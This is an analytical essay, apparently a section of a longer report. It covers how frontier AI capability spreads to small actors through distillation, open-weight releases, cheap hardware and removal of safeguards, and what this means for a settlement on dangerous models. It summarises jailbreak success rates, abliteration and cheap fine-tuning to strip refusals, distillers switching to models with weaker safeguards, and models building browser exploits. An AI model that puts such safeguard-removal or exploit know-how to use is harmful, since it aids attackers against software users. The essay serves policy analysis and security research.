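A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design (AsiaOne). When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练*, 2026).

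Nearly everyone quoted on distillation has a stake in the debate. If it is the main reason for Chinese models' progress, American chip controls look more successful and Chinese engineers less impressive, and each side prefers the account that flatters it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses of distilling its models.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written after the February disclosures, argues that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, while Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude much more broadly. That seems right for February, but DeepSeek's July traffic was about eighty times larger and took only two weeks.

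The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The effort shows that the companies thought the data valuable, but they might distil simply because the alternative costs more. Beren, whose own company also distils, suspects this is the reason. He thinks Chinese experts could write training data as good as what American companies buy, and that the laboratories distil because hiring people is slow and expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes another way for followers to learn from leaders, which is that knowledge of training methods can spread.

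The official's claim is probably too strong. A student model that learned mostly by imitation would rarely beat its teacher, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. However, Moonshot chose the benchmarks, and K3 had several teachers. Testing the claim properly would require training the same base model with and without the teacher's data, then comparing the two at the same cost. Anthropic comes closest, reporting "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but that doesn't show how the companies would have done by other means.

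The dispute matters to a settlement because the effect of blocking distillation depends on which side is right. If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, blocking it would leave open-weight models much further behind, but if it mostly saves money, followers would pay more and reach the same capabilities somewhat later.

### From large firms to small actors

The companies in the advisory, except perhaps the smallest, are not small actors, but small actors benefit when these companies publish the models they have trained. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so any ability that Moonshot took from Fable 5 spread with it, without Fable 5's safeguards.

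With 2.8 trillion weights, K3 is far too large to run on an ordinary computer, but its holders can distil it in turn. They need no account, so nobody can ban them, and they can use Hinton's original method because they can read the full probabilities that a commercial service hides. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, expects more developers to use open-weight models as teachers, and suggests that they may be easier to distil from because people can modify them. The student can be small enough for cheap hardware. It will be worse than K3 overall, but its maker can concentrate on the one skill they want.

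Smaller groups also distil closed models directly. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers were training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

### Secure weights with access for sale

Even if a settlement secured every frontier model's weights perfectly, some capability would still leak if developers kept selling access to the models, because answers that customers will pay for are usually good enough to train another model on.

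One way developers can reduce the leak is to refuse dangerous requests. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Z.ai tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, but gave up after Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Refusals therefore protect against direct copying only as well as those of the least careful provider. If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over into dangerous subjects, even perfect refusals would not stop the leak entirely.

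Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and *Trace Rewriting* studies ways to reword a teacher model's answers so that they stay correct but a student model learns less from them. The three agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. But a developer will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who then gets worse answers without knowing why.

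The surest way to prevent this kind of copying is to sell access to fewer people. Anthropic says it has not observed distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. This is one developer's observation over a few months, but it makes sense, because a copier needs many answers and unusual volume is easy to spot among a few customers. An agreement to restrict all frontier models this way would give up most of their commercial value, and every developer would have an incentive to cheat by selling more widely than its rivals.

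Restricting access later wouldn't undo earlier copying. Anthropic found that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, had trained on transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which it bought from data vendors. A developer can't recall those transcripts, just as it can't recall leaked weights. How capable a model a small actor could still build with them would depend largely on the best base model it could download.

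## Open releases and how far they trail the best closed models

On 3 December 2026, the most capable model that anyone could download was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed model had first reached the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro on a general index 93 days earlier (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Releases like this spread capability further than any known theft has, because everyone can get the weights at once without stealing them.

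Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from about two months to eighteen. Some of that variation reflects real differences between models and between skills, but a lot of it comes from how people measure the lag.

### How to measure a lag

If every model's test score is plotted against its release date, the best closed models form a rising line and the best open-weight models form another line below it. The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in ability, and the horizontal distance is the lag in months.

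Raschka's method is the simplest. For each open-weight model, Raschka counts the days between the first public sale of a closed model with at least the same score and the release of the open weights. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model is released, and a headline figure may give the lag on the release date or on a later one.

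The lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counting from October would cut the lag to 52 days. But Moonshot could still have switched the model off until November, so the later date is the right one for judging what small actors hold.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January 2023. It used its own index, the ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). Open models took an average of 3.5 months to match the closed models' scores, which Epoch rounded to three, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied widely: DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while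 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the gap again with a different rule. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or eight index points.

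The estimated lag depends heavily on the word "significantly". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher outright.

Six months is probably closer than four to what most people mean by "behind". Epoch AI found that the closed frontier gains about 14 index points a year, so the eight-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress (8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9). Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is still a useful figure for cautious planning, since it is roughly the shortest lag that fits the data. The increase from three months to four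 between the two studies is weak evidence that the lag grew, because the method changed and the first study's interval easily includes four.

### Closed models that nobody can buy

These comparisons count only closed models that outsiders can test. Raschka leaves out private models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with them. Epoch leaves out models without enough public benchmark results and notes that the leading companies don't always release their best work. A model that its developer shelves, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, doesn't appear on the chart.

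Open-weight models trail the best models inside the companies by more than the published figures, and outsiders can't tell by how much. This slightly improves the prospects for a settlement, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query.

### Which tests

The choice of benchmark can double the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* finds open-weight models four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. Public benchmarks may understate the lag because developers can tune a model to them, or their questions can end up in the training data. Epoch says its own estimate may be too low for the same reason.

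Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 solved 75 per cent of the problems in a well-known public software benchmark, against 87 per cent for Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private benchmark, which asks models to rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 42 per cent, against 61 for Opus 4.8. It also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

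Easy tests mislead in a different way, because when nearly every model passes, the scores hide a lag that still exists. On one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored 98 per cent and Anthropic's far stronger Mythos Preview scored 95.

Two Artificial Analysis indices place K3.1 Pro differently. Raschka's figures, from one index, put it level with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison reports that on the other it scored 55, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. By contrast, Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts open-weight models 6 to 18 months behind closed ones throughout their history, though this is a general judgement rather than a calculation from one index.

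### Hacking and long tasks

General indices mix mathematics, science and programming, but a settlement is mostly about dangerous skills. Hacking is the dangerous skill that evaluators have measured best.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little security training, and the hardest eight usually require an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, matched a closed model five months older.

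AISI also measured how far each model got through attacks on simulated company networks without human help. The main network has about 20 machines, and the attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was nearly seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

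AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months at hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on the networks falls outside the four-to-seven-month range. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underrated them slightly.

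Long tasks still seem to be a real weakness of open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using data on "time horizons" from the research group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes 50% of the time. Closed models' horizons were 1.74 times as long as those of open-weight models. Since the closed horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, open-weight models lagged by about 4.4 months (5.5 × log₂ 1.74).

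The same calculation shows that a given lag in months can mean different gaps in ability. If closed models doubled their horizons every three months, a 4.4-month lag would mean closed horizons 2.8 times as long. AISI's comparison ended just before a jump of this kind in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains in hacking that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those gains. On a CAISI test of building working attacks from known flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent of the available marks, GPT-5.5 41 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. So *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in claiming in June that open models had made the argument about restricting Mythos irrelevant.

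GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, narrowed some of that distance. Z.ai reported that it beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners. By October it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, matching the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch's figure is the better guide because the index combines several tests and Epoch doesn't sell the model.

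There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks.

### What a settlement inherits

A reasonable estimate is that open releases trail the best closed models by four to seven months, with the lag in hacking nearer to seven. These figures are enough to work out which abilities would already have spread too far for a settlement to control on the day it began.

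Suppose governments signed an agreement on 1 December 2026 that stopped all further open releases. If open models trail the best closed ones by four months, anyone could already download models as capable as any closed model on sale by 1 August. If they trail by seven months, that date would be 1 May.

| Closed model | Release date | Matched by 1 December, seven-month lag | Matched by 1 December, four-month lag |
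|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No | No |

The two lags give different results for Fable 5, the model that the US government put under export controls in June. On Raschka's index, open models had matched it by 1 December. Amazon published the weights of Ergo that day, and Ergo scored about as well as Fable 5. K3.1 Pro, out since November, had already reached the level of Fable 5.1, so even the four-month column overstates the lag in general ability. The seven-month column is closer on Epoch's hacking index.

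Open models generally trail the best closed models by a few months. If that lag is L, then when an agreement takes effect at time T, anyone can already get open models as capable as the best closed models of time T − L.

The capability left in circulation depends on when open releases stop, which may be well after the agreement is signed. If the agreement in the example gave developers until 1 June 2027 to comply, the best open models released by then would match the best closed models of November 2026 to February 2027.

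The rule also gives only a minimum, because it doesn't count any leaked or stolen weights of newer closed models, or any models that small actors have built from purchased answers.

It also assumes that the agreement covers every publisher. If the signatories froze their own models on 1 December while a company outside the agreement kept improving and publishing, that company would catch up with their best models between April and July 2027 at the usual pace. It would probably take somewhat longer, since it would have no newer closed models to distil.

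If a settlement aims only to prevent abilities well above today's frontier, the open models already in circulation are tolerable under its terms. Open releases become a problem when closed models have already crossed the dangerous threshold, or will cross it before the releases stop.

### The dispute of July and August 2026

Governments could restrict open releases before any wider agreement exists, which would limit the capability small actors already have by the time one is reached. American officials considered something like this in the summer of 2026, though mostly for other reasons.

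The occasion was the launch of Kimi K3 at a far lower price than comparable American models. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July, as Just Security recounts. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials had already considered several measures in 2025:

- adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would cut them off from American business without a licence
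- an official advisory warning against Chinese AI companies
- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models

Colleagues who feared harm to innovation had blocked all of these, but some of those colleagues had since left the government, and K3 revived the idea. According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the *New York Times*, the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers.

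The case for limits was mainly about dependence. Cotton (2026), the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the commerce secretary on 29 July that many American start-ups were building on Chinese models. He argued that the models might contain backdoors, which audits can't reliably find. He asked for tighter chip controls, a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, and support for American open models to compete with them, but not for a ban on open weights.

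The technology industry answered with a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI did, although Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had grouped it with the opponents of open weights that same week.

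The signatories argue that open models let organisations use AI without training it themselves or paying frontier prices, create competition, and let customers keep control of their own data. On safety, they say that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that modified versions of a published model "are difficult to trace or reverse", but they don't think this justifies a prohibition.

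Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days later. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main worry was that an authoritarian government could have more powerful models than America's, a risk that doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. His second was misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights could be riskier than closed models in this respect because nobody can withdraw them, but he saw no use in stopping American businesses from running them, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

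Amodei proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he expects it to help attackers more.

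Each side's argument favors its own business. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and two of its three measures would slow its Chinese competitors. Many of the signatories sell the chips, cloud services and software that people use to run free models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the closed companies of wanting the government to remove their open-source competition. That suspicion is fair, but their safety argument could still be right.

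In early August the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies submit closed models for review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and it left the treatment of Chinese models unresolved. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thought the exemption made no sense. He saw no reason why Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 should excuse the model from the tests that a closed version would face. He also argued that, contrary to the common view, a ban on a dangerous open model could be enforced, because most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both.

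The measures that officials debated targeted American companies' dealings with Chinese developers, and would not have removed model files already on other people's machines. Even removing the Chinese models would not have removed the capability, because on Raschka's figures the best American open model was only 84 days behind the best Chinese one.

### Counting only the added risk

Many defenders of open weights argue that we should count only the harm someone could do with a model that they couldn't have done without it. By this measure, publishing the weights adds no harm if a search engine, an older model or a closed service would have helped an attacker just as much.

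*Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by the founder of the open-source publishing software Drupal, sets two conditions for a government to block a release. The government should have clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than shift the downloads to another country. At the time, the author had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but expected that one eventually would. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* goes further, citing research that found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones.

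The added-risk argument is right that comparisons need a baseline, but the result depends heavily on which one people pick. If the baseline is a closed model, it is fair to compare an open release with what attackers can get from the closed service despite the developer's refusals and bans. The open release adds little risk if they can already get nearly everything, but a lot if the closed developer's safeguards mostly work. In the second case, the Open Source Initiative's claim is hard to accept for models whose safeguards users can remove.

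A baseline that includes other open models can also hide the combined risk of many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe from misuse is 1 per cent without any open models, and that each of ten successive releases raises it by half a percentage point. Each release passes the test because it adds little risk compared with the one before, but together they raise the chance to 6 per cent.

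The second part of the test has the same weakness. If Moonshot had held back K3.1 Pro, another company would probably have published something as good within months, so blocking Moonshot alone would have gained little time. Every publisher can make the same argument by pointing to the others. That is a good reason for a government deciding about a single release to let it go ahead. But the parties to a settlement would be deciding about all the releases at once, so they would have to count the whole five points.

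## What a small actor can do with a copy

Whether a copy gives a small actor dangerous ability depends on how hard it is to run the model, get past its safeguards and use it well. To cause physical harm, the actor also needs materials and a place to work.

### The hardware

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of its weights in fast memory. It also needs room for the intermediate results it stores as a conversation goes on. The total is

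memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory

Developers often store weights at two bytes each. Anyone running the model can round them to one byte or half a byte, which saves memory but loses some accuracy. A model with a trillion weights takes 1,000 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per weight and 500 GB at half a byte. The model also needs working memory, which grows with the length of a conversation and the number of conversations handled at once. If that adds a fifth, the totals are 1,200 GB, or 15 H100 chips with 80 GB each, and 600 GB, or 8 chips.

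The table repeats the calculation for three real open-weight models, with each chip rented at $2 an hour. The count for GLM-5.2 comes from Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The count for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, comes from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

| Model | Weights | H100s at one byte | Rent per hour | H100s at half a byte | Rent per hour |
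|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 5 | $10 | 3 | $6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 750 billion | 12 | $24 | 6 | $12 |
| Example above | 1 trillion | 15 | $30 | 8 | $16 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 42 | $84 | 21 | $42 |

Two dollars an hour for an H100 is within the range that Denain and Wu assume large developers pay. A small customer probably pays more, and cloud companies usually rent H100s in machines of eight, so somebody who needs twelve may have to pay for sixteen. Running GLM-5.2 for an evening would still cost a few hundred dollars at most.

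Rounding each weight to one byte seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way because Z.ai appeared to do the same for its own customers, and CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. Rounding to half a byte reduces performance more, by an amount that depends on the model and the task.

Large models are harder to fit on home computers. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 GB of memory, so the trillion-weight model would need 19 of them even at half a byte per weight. But in some desktops, the processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. In 2025 Apple sold one with 512 GB for about $10,000, which is enough for GLM-5.2 at half a byte per weight (450 GB), though not for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 Flash needs only 192 GB. The programmer jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that almost anyone with some savings can now run Flash day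 and night, which is about right on these numbers.

Speed is the other limit. For each token it produces, the machine has to read from memory every weight it uses. Most large open models use only a fraction of their weights per token. If a model uses 40 billion weights per token at half a byte each, the machine has to read 20 GB per token. A desktop that reads 800 GB a second could produce at most 40 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice. That is fast enough for one person to hold a conversation with the model, but too slow to serve many users at once.

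In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds, the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would reach home computers by about April 2027. This is a rough guess, because the study used general benchmarks and predates the large gains in AI hacking ability in spring 2026.

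A small actor also does not have to own chips or rent them directly, since many companies host open-weight models and sell access by the token. A host can refuse a customer, as a closed developer can, but the customer can then go to another host or run the model privately.

### Advice and mass labour

Some harmful uses need only a few good answers. Someone who wants expert advice on a weapon might ask 200 questions and get 2,000 tokens in reply to each, or 400,000 in total. At 20 tokens a second, the desktop machine would produce them in under six hours.

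Other uses need the model to do the work of many people at once, such as running scams on thousands of victims, attacking hundreds of companies or carrying out a large research programme. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that an eight-chip server produces 4,000 tokens a second in total and that one AI agent working without pause uses 40. The server can then run 100 agents. A campaign with 10,000 agents would need 100 servers, or 800 chips, and would cost about $1.2 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. It would produce about a trillion tokens a month, more than two million times as many as the person asking for advice would use.

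The number of chips an actor needs is the larger of two quantities:

- the chips needed to hold the model in memory
- the tokens per second wanted ÷ the tokens per second each chip produces

Treaty limits on chip clusters restrain mass labour far more than advice, because advice requires only enough memory to hold the model, while mass labour soon requires more hardware to generate all its tokens. If a government could limit every small actor to eight chips, the campaign would shrink from 10,000 agents to 100, but the person seeking advice would be unaffected. To stop advice too, the limit would have to be lower than the hardware needed to hold the model, which for GLM-5.3 Flash at half a byte per parameter is three H100s or one expensive desktop. A limit that low would cover many universities, hospitals and hobbyists.

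Some products of a small amount of computing can be copied as freely as the model itself. An exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in software) may take a few hundred chip-hours to develop, and its owner can then use it against every computer with the flaw without running the model again. Chip limits do little against this kind of use, which can cause harm as widespread as that of a large campaign.

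### Removing the safeguards

A developer can protect a model by putting filters around it that screen requests and answers, and by training it to refuse harmful requests. Baptista and Chen, reporting on the launch of GLM-5.3, write that the protections Z.ai said it had added included systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights. Somebody who runs the model on their own machine can leave the filters out, which is why the UK AI Security Institute describes such external safeguards as trivial to disable.

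The trained refusals of the leading open models are inconsistent even before anyone tampers with them. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with hacking that stated a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even under the most effective of thirty public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits, with up to 300 steps each. Those tasks didn't mention a crime, and building exploits is ordinary work for security staff, but an attacker can leave out the criminal purpose too.

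SaferAI got a starker result when it evaluated GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web, the model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's and CAISI's results are compatible because the two groups asked for help in different ways. Together, the results suggest that GLM-5.2 responds much more to the stated purpose of a request than to its content.

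GLM-5.3 is better protected, but still weakly. Anthropic's researchers tested it in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the techniques, so the comparison with Claude deserves less weight than the result for GLM-5.3. Other closed models also do worse than Claude. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

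All these results are for models with unmodified weights, which is why CAISI calls its own figures a lower bound. Someone with a copy can fine-tune the refusals away in minutes or remove them with a method called abliteration. This method is based on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which found that refusal depends on one simple pattern in a model's internal activity. The paper identified the pattern in 13 open-weight chat models, and editing it out left their other abilities nearly intact.

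Removing a model's safeguards also costs little. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2's 70-billion-weight chat model for under $200. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3, a much larger model, at about $1,200. A single criminal could pay that, and then upload the altered weights for everyone else. A settlement should therefore assume that small actors who have a model have it without safeguards.

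### Filtering the training data

Refusals only hide what a model knows, whereas filtering its training data leaves nothing to uncover.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the tenfold advantage over later defences that the UK AI Security Institute reported. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did poorly on questions about such threats and about as well as unfiltered ones on everything else. The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, roughly the length of two thousand books. The filtered models resisted this through 10,000 training steps.

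This is the best result anyone has for protecting a model that an attacker already holds, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for instance through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge but not the ability to reason, so a holder who can find the right papers can ask the model to explain them. The holder has to know which papers to look for, which is a real obstacle for a novice but hardly one for a trained biologist.

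The result may not carry over to models a hundred times larger. A large model might work out some of the missing facts from the chemistry and biology that the filter left in. This might explain why filtering did not work on gpt-oss in the test mentioned earlier.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much filtering developers already do. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into it, but the details and effectiveness of their methods are not public. Filtering takes place before or during training, so it can make future releases safer but cannot change models that people have already downloaded.

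### How much skill hacking still takes

Hacking is the clearest test of what a copy adds, because the attacker needs no laboratory or materials. It is still unclear how much expertise the attacker needs.

In July 2026, a small actor with a copy of a model's weights seemed able to do quite a lot. The American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

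In Anthropic's test, which gave each model ten attempts at each flaw, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Vonk's summary. On a harder set of 100 tasks in other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. These success rates are low, but an attacker can try again, and a failed attempt on a private machine uses only computing time.

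Anthropic also had one of its researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. The researcher was an expert, and a beginner might achieve much less with the same amount of attention.

In an Epoch AI experiment designed around a less skilled attacker, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*) studied the "patch gap", the time between programmers publishing a fix and users receiving it. Anyone can read a published fix for Firefox and work out what was wrong, but this used to take time and expertise, or access to a restricted frontier model.

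For each of the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, GLM-5.3 built a web page that stole a file from anyone who opened it, without a click. It used only information that was public when each version came out, and had up to 48 hours per version. Its fastest success took 12 hours. Each version cost about $1,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent a twelve-chip machine for under two days, so a limit on large clusters wouldn't have prevented this.

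No company hosting the model, including Z.ai, refused the researchers' requests. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, as an attacker presumably would.

The result has several limits. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including trial and error and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. On RAND's scale, an amateur has a budget of $1,000, and a lone professional hacker has less than $100,000 for one operation. Some of the project's cost came from doing the research carefully, which a criminal could skip. A similar effort against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 combined with the one it had read about. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed the second flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it.

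I would not rely too heavily on the low cost per version, but the set-up cost is paid only once. Whoever works out how to get such results from a model can package the method as software, and the next user needs neither the $100,000 nor the expertise. A copy does seem to give a small actor dangerous hacking ability, at least against software whose makers are slow to deliver fixes.

### Attacks so far

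Attackers have begun to use such packages. On 24 November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) discusses "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let a model plan and carry out an attack by itself. Security testers wrote them to find holes in their clients' systems. The NCSC attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to the use of these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models against the developers' rules.

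The most prominent framework is Artex. It was reportedly behind an October incident at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC's assessment is less alarming than the Firefox study. Attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the frameworks gave the typical attacker no new kind of ability. The frameworks made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper, which makes these attacks a case of mass labour. The attacks are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be quieter. Good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

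Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts were not yet seeing the exploitation of software flaws rise in line with their discovery, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Both statements can be true if attackers mostly used AI to find forgotten passwords and unprotected systems faster, and seldom to build new exploits the way GLM-5.3 did in the laboratory. A gap between what a model can do and what criminals do with it is normal a few months after release, and it may close.

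It is hard to say how much of the rise comes from uncontrolled copies, because the NCSC mentions open models and resold access to closed models together and gives no breakdown. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC expected most attackers to repurpose commercial and open-source models because only the most capable states could build their own.

Better counting will not settle the question soon either. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on the people they catch misusing their models, but nobody monitors a model running on a private machine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled attackers may choose open models for this reason, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Clumsy attacks are also easier to detect, so if most known cases involve noisy tools and unpatched systems, that may be partly because investigators find those cases first.

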